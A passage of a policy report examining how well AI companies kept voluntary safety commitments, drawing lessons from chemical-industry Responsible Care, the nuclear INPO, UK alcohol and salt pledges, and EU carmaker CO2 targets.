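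The comparison also puts specific promises at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers scored them more strictly. To earn the point for risk coverage, a company had to show that it had tested for every listed risk, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. For vague promises, the researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Vague wording may therefore have raised some scores without improving what companies did.

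A better test would compare companies that made the same promise in different words. If the two researchers who scored the promises disagreed less often about the specific ones, that would at least show that precision makes compliance easier to judge.

In one case, precise wording did make it easier to hold companies to account. The companies had promised to pay significant attention to whether models could "self-replicate", or make copies of themselves. A year later, Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it did not test for it specifically, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. Readers can compare what Meta promised with what it did instead and decide whether that is good enough.

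The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower at the company said, "We basically failed at the process." But the companies had not promised to test for any minimum time or to act on the results, so OpenAI could reasonably claim to have kept its word.

### What a zero means

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it did not show that the exercises covered misuse, harm to society and national security. Adobe had red-teamed Firefly but also scored zero, for a similar reason. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, so a company could keep most of the others without disclosing it publicly.

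This problem is worst for model weights, because a detailed description of a company's security could help thieves. If 60% of companies restricted access to their weights properly but only half of those said so publicly, the researchers would give a point to 30% of all companies and a zero to the other 70%. About 43% of the companies with a zero would have kept the promise.

Most of the companies that scored zero could probably have revealed more about their security, since three others did so without apparent harm. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on who could use the model weights.

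A point can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and did not inspect their practices. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all belonged to the same consortium run by a US government institute, but the researchers could not establish that members shared sensitive information about risks there. A point also does not show whether the promise changed what the company did.

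The companies' own accounts do not settle these questions either. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers rejected this claim because they counted only sharing that went beyond what was already public. Both readings are arguable, and no one had the authority to choose between them. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on information sharing and public reporting.

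Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they have done about each promise and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a public page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. The researchers also want promises that suit each company's business, because it made little sense to ask companies that develop hardly any models for strong protection of model weights. Nvidia and Anthropic made the same promises when they signed the accord, although their businesses are very different.

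### What the newer scores add

The scores for the 2023 commitments are out of date because they cover models that the companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for July 2026 does not rescore those commitments, but its 37 indicators cover many of the same subjects, including outside testing, bug bounties and watermarks.

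| Company | 2023 commitments, end of 2024 | Index overall, December 2025 | Index overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F | D- | D |

The companies rank in much the same order in both assessments, except that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. Changes between the two editions of the index are harder to interpret, because the July edition added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. A company's overall grade could have fallen even if it tested its models just as carefully as before.

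Some practices have improved. In 2024, Meta's bounty programme excluded important concerns such as getting a model to help with misuse, according to Transformer. By 2026, Meta's bounties covered catastrophic risks, according to the index. The index also praises OpenAI's use of external testers and Google DeepMind's watermarks. The 2023 commitments covered all three practices, but the companies may have improved for other reasons.

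Companies received much lower grades in the index for existential safety, which covers strategies for preventing extreme harm from very advanced AI and the research and controls that support them. No company received more than a D+. The 2023 commitments included safety research in general terms, but not a strategy of this kind.

The grades for information sharing are an imperfect check on whether companies keep the commitments they sign, because the institute bases the grades partly on signatures. Its indicators include the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice and whether a company answered the institute's own survey. A company can therefore improve its grade by being more open without making its models any safer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time for the December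 2025 edition.

Signing the Seoul commitments did not guarantee a good grade. Mistral signed them but came last of the nine companies graded in July, below Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not among the sixteen signatories that Wang and colleagues list. xAI also signed and scored below Alibaba.

The reviewers found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what these companies do. Axios took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Erosion describes the companies' abandoned or weakened promises to pause much better than the testing and reporting they promised in 2023, parts of which have improved.

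## Membership rules and peer pressure in chemicals and nuclear power

AI companies have been making joint promises only since 2023, so there is little evidence yet of what happens when one signatory persistently does less than the others. The chemical and nuclear power industries have dealt with such companies for decades. Each industry began to regulate itself after a disaster at a single company.

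In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends inspectors to every plant. In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. About five years later, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care. The code originally had no outside inspectors, and researchers have found little sign that it reduced its members' pollution. INPO's record looks much better, but it is harder to test.

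### A code without outside checks

Most trade associations don't regulate their members' environmental practices. Jennifer Nash points out that the exceptions are in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. The chemical industry was a clear case. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

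The chemical industry's main association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no pollution levels. Members had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each decided how much to reduce. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

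Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so, and it offered help to slow members instead. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The leniency was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

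There was a reasonable case that Responsible Care could work without penalties if informal pressures were strong enough. Chief executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, even in a closed meeting. Engineers who meet regularly can copy one another's better methods. A company that has promised in writing to listen to its neighbours may gradually come to believe it should.

### Why dirtier companies joined

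*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways such a programme can fail. Companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining (free riding), or they may join and then make little effort (moral hazard). The programme may also attract the companies with the most to hide (adverse selection).

Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year in goodwill to a clean company and $8 million to a dirty one, which faces more lawsuits and protests. If nobody checks compliance and membership costs $4 million in fees and paperwork, only the dirty company joins. If inspectors make members comply, the cost might be $2 million for the clean company, which already does most of what the code requires, and $15 million for the dirty one, so only the clean company joins.

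King and Lenox tested this with official reports on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected for its size and line of business.

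Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. So were larger companies, better-known ones and those that made little besides chemicals, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join or clean ones left over time. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

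Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler of two analyses, they improved more slowly. The other analysis adjusted for permanent differences between companies and found no statistically significant effect of membership, but its estimate relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention towards companies outside it, in which case it would have done more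 to reduce non-members' emissions than members'.

### Separating the code from the companies that chose it

A simple comparison between members and non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join. Suppose members cut their pollution by 10% and non-members by 12%. If the members had older plants and would have achieved only a 6% reduction without the code, the code increased their reduction by 4 percentage points. If they had already ordered cleaner equipment and would have achieved 15%, the code shrank it by 5 points. The emissions figures alone can't show which is true.

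Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem by using instrumental variables, which are influences on membership that should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution. One set came from a company's other plants. If local officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the company to join, and its plant in Louisiana will become a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect the Louisiana plant's pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use the differences in membership that such pressures explain and leave out those that reflect the Louisiana plant's own prospects. A second set included whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

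In a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Members' emissions didn't necessarily rise from one year to the next, because pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The 15.9% difference put a member roughly four years behind where it would otherwise have been.

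The method depends on assumptions that are hard to prove. If engineers in New Jersey developed a cleaner process and sent it to Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would directly affect Louisiana's pollution and distort the estimate. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average change in members' pollution relative to their size, apart from a 7–9% rise in toxic air pollution in some versions of the analysis. It is safer to conclude that the early code did not reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by exactly 15.9%.

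King and Lenox had already suggested that membership might make a company worse because it works a little like insurance. A member that causes an accident can tell a court or a journalist that it was following accepted practice, so it has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

The code may have worked better against accidents than against routine pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had fewer accidents. Such a difference is plausible because an explosion costs a company far more than a slow leak recorded only in an official database.

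### What changed when outside auditors arrived

The association eventually replaced its codes with a new management system and made certification by an outside auditor compulsory from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's critical research with a direct role in improving the programme. New leaders also disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

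The early studies left open the possibility that certification would make the code effective, but later studies did not show that it did. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after certification began, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. With this method, if members' emissions fell by 20% and non-members' by 18%, only the difference of 2 percentage points would be attributed to certification. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

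These results don't prove that certification was useless, since a small benefit could be lost in the noise. The code also had less left to add by then. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988. But there is a less comforting explanation, which is that auditors were certifying a management system and not a level of pollution. A company with tidy procedures and high emissions could pass. The White House accord's auditors would be in a similar position. (Chemical companies also hired their own certifiers, and experiments on auditor independence suggest that this matters.)

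The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. This drop doesn't show that the audits work, because the industry's emissions were also falling when nobody audited compliance with the Responsible Care code.

### Protecting a shared reputation

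*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) offers an explanation for why companies kept Responsible Care going if it did so little about pollution. People who can't tell a careful chemical company from a careless one will blame both when either has an accident. The companies therefore share a reputation, which any one of them can spoil for all.

The researchers used share prices to measure the damage. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days with what the overall market's movement would predict.

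| Period | Typical loss for other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

In the middle period, a company worth $5 billion could therefore expect to lose about $55 million because of an accident at another company's plant. Responsible Care seems to have removed most of this risk, because accidents at member companies no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much. Members got no more protection than non-members, so a company could benefit without joining.

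Barnett and King think better communication was the likely cause. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and larger companies helped smaller ones respond when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. But Barnett and King did not measure how much each company communicated. Investors might also have been calming down as Bhopal receded into the past, though they tested for this and found no significant sign of it.

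On pollution, the code seems to have earned the industry some trust without improving its members' conduct. Accidents are harder to judge, because if members did have fewer of them, investors may have been partly right to treat each one as bad luck instead of evidence about the whole industry. Share prices also reflect only what investors expect an accident to cost, not what neighbours think of a plant.

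King and Lenox explain why a shared reputation is a weaker motive for good conduct than a shared resource. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish regardless of public opinion, whereas chemical companies were worried about public opinion itself, which they could change either by cleaning up or by advertising.

### How nuclear operators put pressure on one another

The nuclear companies also shared a reputation. INPO's founding chairman said that after Three Mile Island each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea and describes how pressure on a badly run plant increases in stages.

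INPO starts by sending a team to the plant, usually for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize good work and are hard to fool. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work as well as reading the procedures. The plant's managers then receive a detailed list of weaknesses and must say how they will fix them.

The institute also rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, INPO's president shows the ratings with the companies' names. An executive whose plant is rated 4 sits among peers whose companies could suffer from an accident there. Many of them run plants with better ratings, so he would find it hard to argue that the standard is unrealistic.

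A poor rating can also cost an operator money. Operators insure their plants against damage and long shutdowns through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums. An operator that left INPO to avoid an embarrassing inspection would therefore risk losing its insurance.

If all of this fails, INPO can tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants and can shut them down, about a company that refuses to improve. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak freely to inspectors. King and Lenox (2000) counted two occasions when INPO had revealed its assessment to the NRC, one of which led to a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat can work even if INPO rarely carries it out,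 as long as executives believe in it.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the hardest test of this system in its first decade. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but private embarrassment was not enough to make Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, do much about it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

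INPO was more effective after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan dealt mostly with the operators. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote to the company that its senior management was the real problem and that he did not expect its approach to change. The letter became public, and within months the company's president resigned and its chief executive announced that he would retire early. The NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989.

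Sceptics of self-regulation can say that industry inspectors knew for years that Peach Bottom was badly run, and that a government agency had to close it. Defenders can reply that INPO saw the deeper problem in the company's management, and that its judgement carried weight because it came from people in the same business. A trade association that only offered help would probably not have written a letter like INPO's.

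### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors became much more reliable in INPO's first decade. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Rees thought INPO deserved much of the credit.

But after Three Mile Island, the NRC also put more of its own inspectors at plants and set tougher requirements for training and emergency planning. Operators were gaining experience too, and each had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since it had to buy replacement electricity while a reactor was idle. Nobody can confidently separate these causes, because every American operator joined INPO at about the same time. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, researchers could study Responsible Care only because many chemical companies stayed outside it.

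The evidence is therefore stronger for the programme with disappointing results, while the case for the apparently successful one rests largely on the judgement of people who know the industry well. Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

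### Which of these conditions AI companies share

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 companies in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Every operator of a US nuclear plant, more than 50 at first | Six companies |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO's staff and people from other operators | An internal team and an auditor |
| Who sees a bad result | The association | The other chief executives, and the NRC if necessary | A committee of the company's own board |
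| Cost of lagging | Some embarrassment | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible shutdown | None stated |

The accord has the fewest members, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But AI companies compete for customers in a way that nuclear operators did not. In the 1980s an operator mostly sold electricity in its own region at regulated prices, so it could not take a neighbour's customers by cutting corners, and it lost nothing by showing the neighbour how to run a reactor better. An AI company that releases a dangerous model early may win customers from all its rivals, and its chief executive might accept a good deal of embarrassment in return.

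AI companies seem to share a reputation, at least with voters and legislators. The voters who favoured stricter guardrails in Quinnipiac's poll wanted them across companies. Customers may react differently because they can easily switch to another chatbot, and an accident at one developer could even benefit the others. Researchers could apply Barnett and King's method to the Hugging Face attack and see whether shares in Google, Meta and Nvidia fell when the news came out. Even if shares fell, the companies might respond as the chemical industry did, with more tours and advertisements.

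Of these conditions, AI companies in the United States most clearly lack a regulator that can step in when self-regulation fails. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but no federal agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. The European Union comes closer, since the AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the European market. The lack of a regulator matters especially for deployment thresholds, because INPO did not decide when a plant was too dangerous to run, even though its ratings encouraged operators to do better. If AI companies set up a similar institute without such a regulator, nobody could force a company to withdraw a dangerous model, as the NRC forced Peach Bottom to shut down.

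AI companies have also shown little willingness to expose a competitor that lags on safety. Their executives criticise one another freely in public, but a rival's criticism is not very credible when the rival has not inspected anything. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could copy INPO's inspections and ratings. The companies would not have to reveal how their models work, because a single rating for each company would be enough to embarrass an executive. They might still refuse, because a bad rating could leak to customers and antitrust lawyers would ask what the companies planned to do to the lowest-rated one.

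## Promises with and without numerical targets in food, alcohol and cars

The chemical companies in Responsible Care promised to keep reducing their pollution but never said by how much. Companies in other industries have promised to meet numerical targets by specific dates, and their record gives some idea of whether AI safety statements would work better with numbers.

Companies can avoid a dispute by leaving a measure out of their promise, or by including it without saying how much they will do. Drinks companies in England did both in 2011. British food companies had numerical targets for salt from 2006, until the government moved them into a looser scheme. In 1998, European carmakers promised to meet a numerical target, but they missed it.

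### Alcohol pledges without price

The Public Health Responsibility Deal was a partnership in which companies, health bodies and the British government agreed voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work in England. Health Secretary Andrew Lansley launched it in March 2011. He argued that partnership would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. Everyone who joined accepted five core commitments, such as to "foster a culture of responsible drinking", and none of the five included a number.

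Six health organisations took part in the talks on alcohol and then refused to sign. They called the drinks industry's pledges "not specific or measurable" in their joint statement (Royal College of Physicians, *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*). They also complained that the pledges did not tackle the availability or promotion of alcohol, and that the government had not said what it would do if the pledges failed. The organisations had proposed their own pledges, including one not to advertise alcohol on price, but said nobody had considered them.

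The government had excluded price from the start. A spokesman said this was to avoid breaching competition law, according to the Morning Advertiser's *Health groups walk away from Responsibility Deal* (2011), while Lansley said it was to avoid conflicts of interest, according to the BBC's *Health groups reject 'responsibility deal' on alcohol*. Competition law is a serious reason, because brewers who agree on a minimum price for beer are fixing prices, even if the agreement benefits their customers' health. AI companies would face a similar problem if they agreed on when to release their models.

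But competition law did not stop the government from setting a price itself. In March 2012 it announced a minimum price per unit of alcohol for England. On the same day, the drinks companies made their most ambitious pledge, to remove a billion units a year from the market. (A British unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, the amount in a little less than half a pint of ordinary beer.) In 2013 the government abandoned the minimum price. Most of the remaining health bodies then left the Deal's alcohol network, which disbanded in 2015.

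Hawkins and McCambridge (2019), in *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, interviewed 26 officials, politicians, campaigners and academics about these events. They concluded that the Deal had kept measures the industry would not accept off the political agenda, which would be a form of regulatory pre-emption. But they chose not to interview anyone from the industry, and a minimum price did get onto the agenda for about a year. Scotland, which the Deal did not cover, passed a minimum price law and brought it into force in 2018 after long legal challenges from the industry. This contrast suggests that the Deal may have hindered a minimum price in England, but the Scottish government had proposed the policy in 2008, before the Deal existed.

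### What the alcohol pledges added

The government funded a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to evaluate the Deal. As part of this work, *Are the Public Health Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges likely to improve public health?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) compared the pledges with fourteen reviews of research on reducing drinking. It also placed each proposed action on a scale from doing nothing, through giving people information, to removing their choice altogether. About 60% of the actions only gave information.

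Most of the pledges relied on methods that the researchers rated as probably ineffective or as lacking good evidence. The clearest exception was the pledge to prevent sales to children by having shops ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. Labels showing a drink's alcohol content can help people work out what they are drinking, but the researchers thought labels would have little effect on how much they drink. No pledge covered higher taxes or shorter opening hours, which were among the methods the researchers rated as effective.

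So the drinks companies left out much of what was most likely to work. The health bodies might not have got those measures into the Deal even by withholding their support, since companies were unlikely to agree voluntarily to higher taxes.

In a companion paper, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, the same team asked how much of what the signatories planned was due to the Deal. They read the plans for four of the pledges and sorted each action by whether the Deal had probably caused it, possibly caused it, or come too late to cause it. For example, a promise to develop a new weak beer by 2015 would count as probably due to the Deal, but a statement that a company's labels had met the standard since 2007 would not.

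The researchers judged that 11% of the 432 actions were probably due to the Deal and another 24% were possibly due to it. The other 65% had already happened or were under way. These judgements are fairly subjective, but the researchers took companies' plans at face value, which they thought made the Deal look more effective than it was.

The billion-unit pledge did much better than the rest, with 36% probably due to the Deal and 43% possibly. It had a clear number and a deadline of December 2015. The number alone doesn't explain this result, because the labelling pledge had one too. Companies promised suitable labels on more than 80% of products by December 2013, but they had already agreed to very similar labels in 2007. A numerical target doesn't make an agreement deeper if companies were going to meet it anyway.

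The billion units were also hard to count. Some companies reported the total they had removed, others the amount per year or per week, so the researchers could not add the figures up. Of 22 signatories' plans, ten involved new lower-alcohol drinks and only five involved reducing the alcohol in existing ones. A new drink removes alcohol from the market only if people buy it instead of a stronger one. Suppose a brewer sells a million pints of a new beer containing 1.5 units each, alongside its usual beer, which contains 2.5. If every pint replaces one of the usual beer, a million units disappear. If half the pints are extra, switching removes 500,000 units but the extra pints add 750,000, so people drink more alcohol than before, even though the brewer could still report a million units removed.

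Lansley's successor, Jeremy Hunt, said in *New Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges published* that the industry "is taking one billion units out of the market". According to Hawkins and McCambridge, the evaluation found that companies had not fully achieved either this pledge or the one on labelling. The billion-unit target was badly measured, but it still gave outsiders a way to contradict the minister. The evaluators could not accurately assess progress on three vaguer pledges, on information in pubs, information in shops and advertising, because these lacked clear deadlines and measurable results.

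### Salt targets and what replaced them

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a public body at arm's length from ministers, set out to cut average daily salt intake from 9.5 grams to 6 grams by 2010. Most of the salt British people eat is already in their food when they buy it, so the agency concentrated on manufacturers. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how the agency consulted the industry and in 2006 published targets for 85 types of food.

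*Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) explains the reasoning behind the targets. They were to cut the salt in each type of food by roughly 10–20% within four years, and the agency would set stricter targets after two. People hardly notice such small cuts. A common target also keeps a bakery that cuts its salt from losing customers to one that doesn't.

The scheme was voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did not cooperate. The agency tracked the salt in individual products. It also measured the salt in 24-hour urine collections from random samples of adults, which is much more reliable than asking people what they eat.

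By 2011 bread contained 20% less salt than ten years earlier, and average intake had fallen by 1.4 grams, to 8.1 grams a day. This was a noticeable reduction, but the scheme failed by its own headline target because the agency had wanted a cut of 3.5 grams by 2010.

In 2010 Lansley moved responsibility for nutrition to his own department, and the next year salt became part of the Responsibility Deal. MacGregor and his co-authors say that he wanted to scrap the targets for 2012, kept them after lobbying, and refused to set new ones for 2014. He also let companies report progress in their own way. Companies that had already met the 2012 targets had no need to go further. The government published new targets in 2014, to be met by 2017, but many were weaker than it had first suggested. (All three authors belong to or work for the campaign that helped design the original scheme, so they are not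 neutral about its replacement.)

In a 2019 study, Anthony Laverty and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this change using an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. Their data came from urine surveys of adults aged 19 to 64 in 2000–01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014.

| | Yearly fall in daily salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
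| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g |

After three years of the slower trend, a man would be eating about 0.27 grams (roughly a twentieth of a teaspoon) more salt a day than if the old trend had continued. That is tiny for one person, but Laverty and colleagues simulated both trends across England's population and estimated that the slowdown had caused about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If nothing changed, they expected another 26,000 cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025.

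### Other reasons why progress on salt slowed

Manufacturers probably made the easy reductions first. Cutting a tenth of the salt from a very salty soup is simple, but after several such cuts customers start to complain. Tom Sanders, a nutrition professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, thought that salt reduction had "hit the buffers" partly because many people dislike unsalted food and salt is a preservative.

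Laverty and colleagues partly allowed for this by rerunning the simulation on the assumption that progress would have slowed even under the old scheme. This cut the estimated extra cases of heart disease and stroke from 9,900 to 6,100 for the period up to 2018, and from 26,000 to 14,000 for 2019 to 2025. But they had to guess how quickly progress would have slowed. If it would have slowed as much as it actually did, the Deal caused no extra disease. Alun Hughes, another of the experts, called the study good work but said its assumption about what would have happened without the Deal was "impossible to verify".

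The study also had only two surveys from after 2010, one of them from the year the Deal began. Data from food diaries make the slowdown look less certain. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* used such diaries and found that sodium intake in the UK fell by 16% between 2008–09 and 2016–17, mostly because manufacturers changed their recipes. That is about the same as the 15% fall from 2003 to 2011, even though the Deal was in force for most of the later period. Diaries are less reliable than urine tests, and the periods overlap, so this doesn't refute Laverty and colleagues, but it makes their estimates of extra disease look less certain.

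Even if the Deal did slow progress, the change in targets may not have been the reason. The government changed the targets, the monitoring and the threat of legislation at about the same time, and the 2012 targets stayed in place at first. The salt case therefore supports combining independent targets, public measurement and a believable threat, but it doesn't show how much the numerical targets would have achieved alone. The British government evidently still thought them useful, because it later set another round. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* examines that round's possible health benefits.

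### The carmakers miss their target in public

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% less than in 1995, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars*. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) explains that the companies wanted to avoid EU legislation.

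The Commission reported on progress every year. In 2003 the average new car emitted almost 12% less than in 1995. Steady progress towards 25% would have required about 15% by then, so readers of the reports could see five years before the deadline that the carmakers were behind. In 2005 an unnamed Commission source quoted in Just Auto's *Belgium cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* predicted that they would end up at 145 to 148 grams, and said this was common knowledge in the Commission but "politically incorrect to say".

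Even that prediction was too optimistic. The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams, so the industry had made only about two thirds of the promised cut. The European Commission (2010) concluded that the aims of its strategy, which included the carmakers' promise, "were only partly achieved".

Legislators did not wait for the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) recalls that in February 2007 the Commission said the EU would also miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. The regulation set a binding average of 130 grams, phased in by 2015, with a penalty for every gram above it. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009) says that the failure of the voluntary promise, already quite clear by 2006, inspired the binding targets. Transport & Environment is a campaign group with an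 interest in that account, but the order of events is consistent with it.

Because of the old promise, legislators already had a unit, a test and a system for collecting the results, so they could debate where to set the limit without first inventing a way to measure emissions. The carmakers had promised to reach 140 grams collectively, so no single company had broken its word when they missed the target. Legislators corrected this weakness in the regulation by giving each manufacturer its own target.

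The target did not lead to a law quickly, however. Regulation came eleven years after the promise, and a sceptic could say that the carmakers used a target they didn't meet to delay it by a decade. The voluntary promise may also have contributed little to the progress. Transport & Environment attributes the wave of fuel-saving models in 2008 to high oil prices, new car taxes and the approaching regulation.

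### The promises compared

| Promise | Number | Did it ask for more than companies already did? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol information in pubs, 2011 | None | Unclear | Evaluators could not measure it |
| Alcohol labels, 2011 | Over 80% of products by December 2013 | Very little | Not fully achieved |
| Removing alcohol from the market, 2012 | One billion units a year by December 2015 | Partly | Not fully achieved, according to the evaluation |
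| Salt targets, 2006 | Separate targets for 85 types of food by 2010 | Yes | Intake fell, but well short of the 6-gram goal |
| Salt in the Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Targets for 2012, none for 2014 | Partly | Intake fell more slowly, according to urine surveys |
| Carmakers' CO2 promise, 1998 | 140 grams per kilometre by 2008 | Yes | Missed by about 14 grams; binding limits followed |

Companies missed nearly every numerical target in the table, so these cases give little reason to think that including a number makes companies keep a promise. They give better reason to think that outsiders will notice when companies break a promise that includes one. Numerical targets seem to have worked best where someone other than the companies measured the results and where legislation was a real possibility.

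### How companies get round a number

The simplest way for companies to avoid a demanding target is to negotiate an easy one, as the drinks companies did with their labels. The food industry also seems to have got some of the 2017 salt targets weakened.

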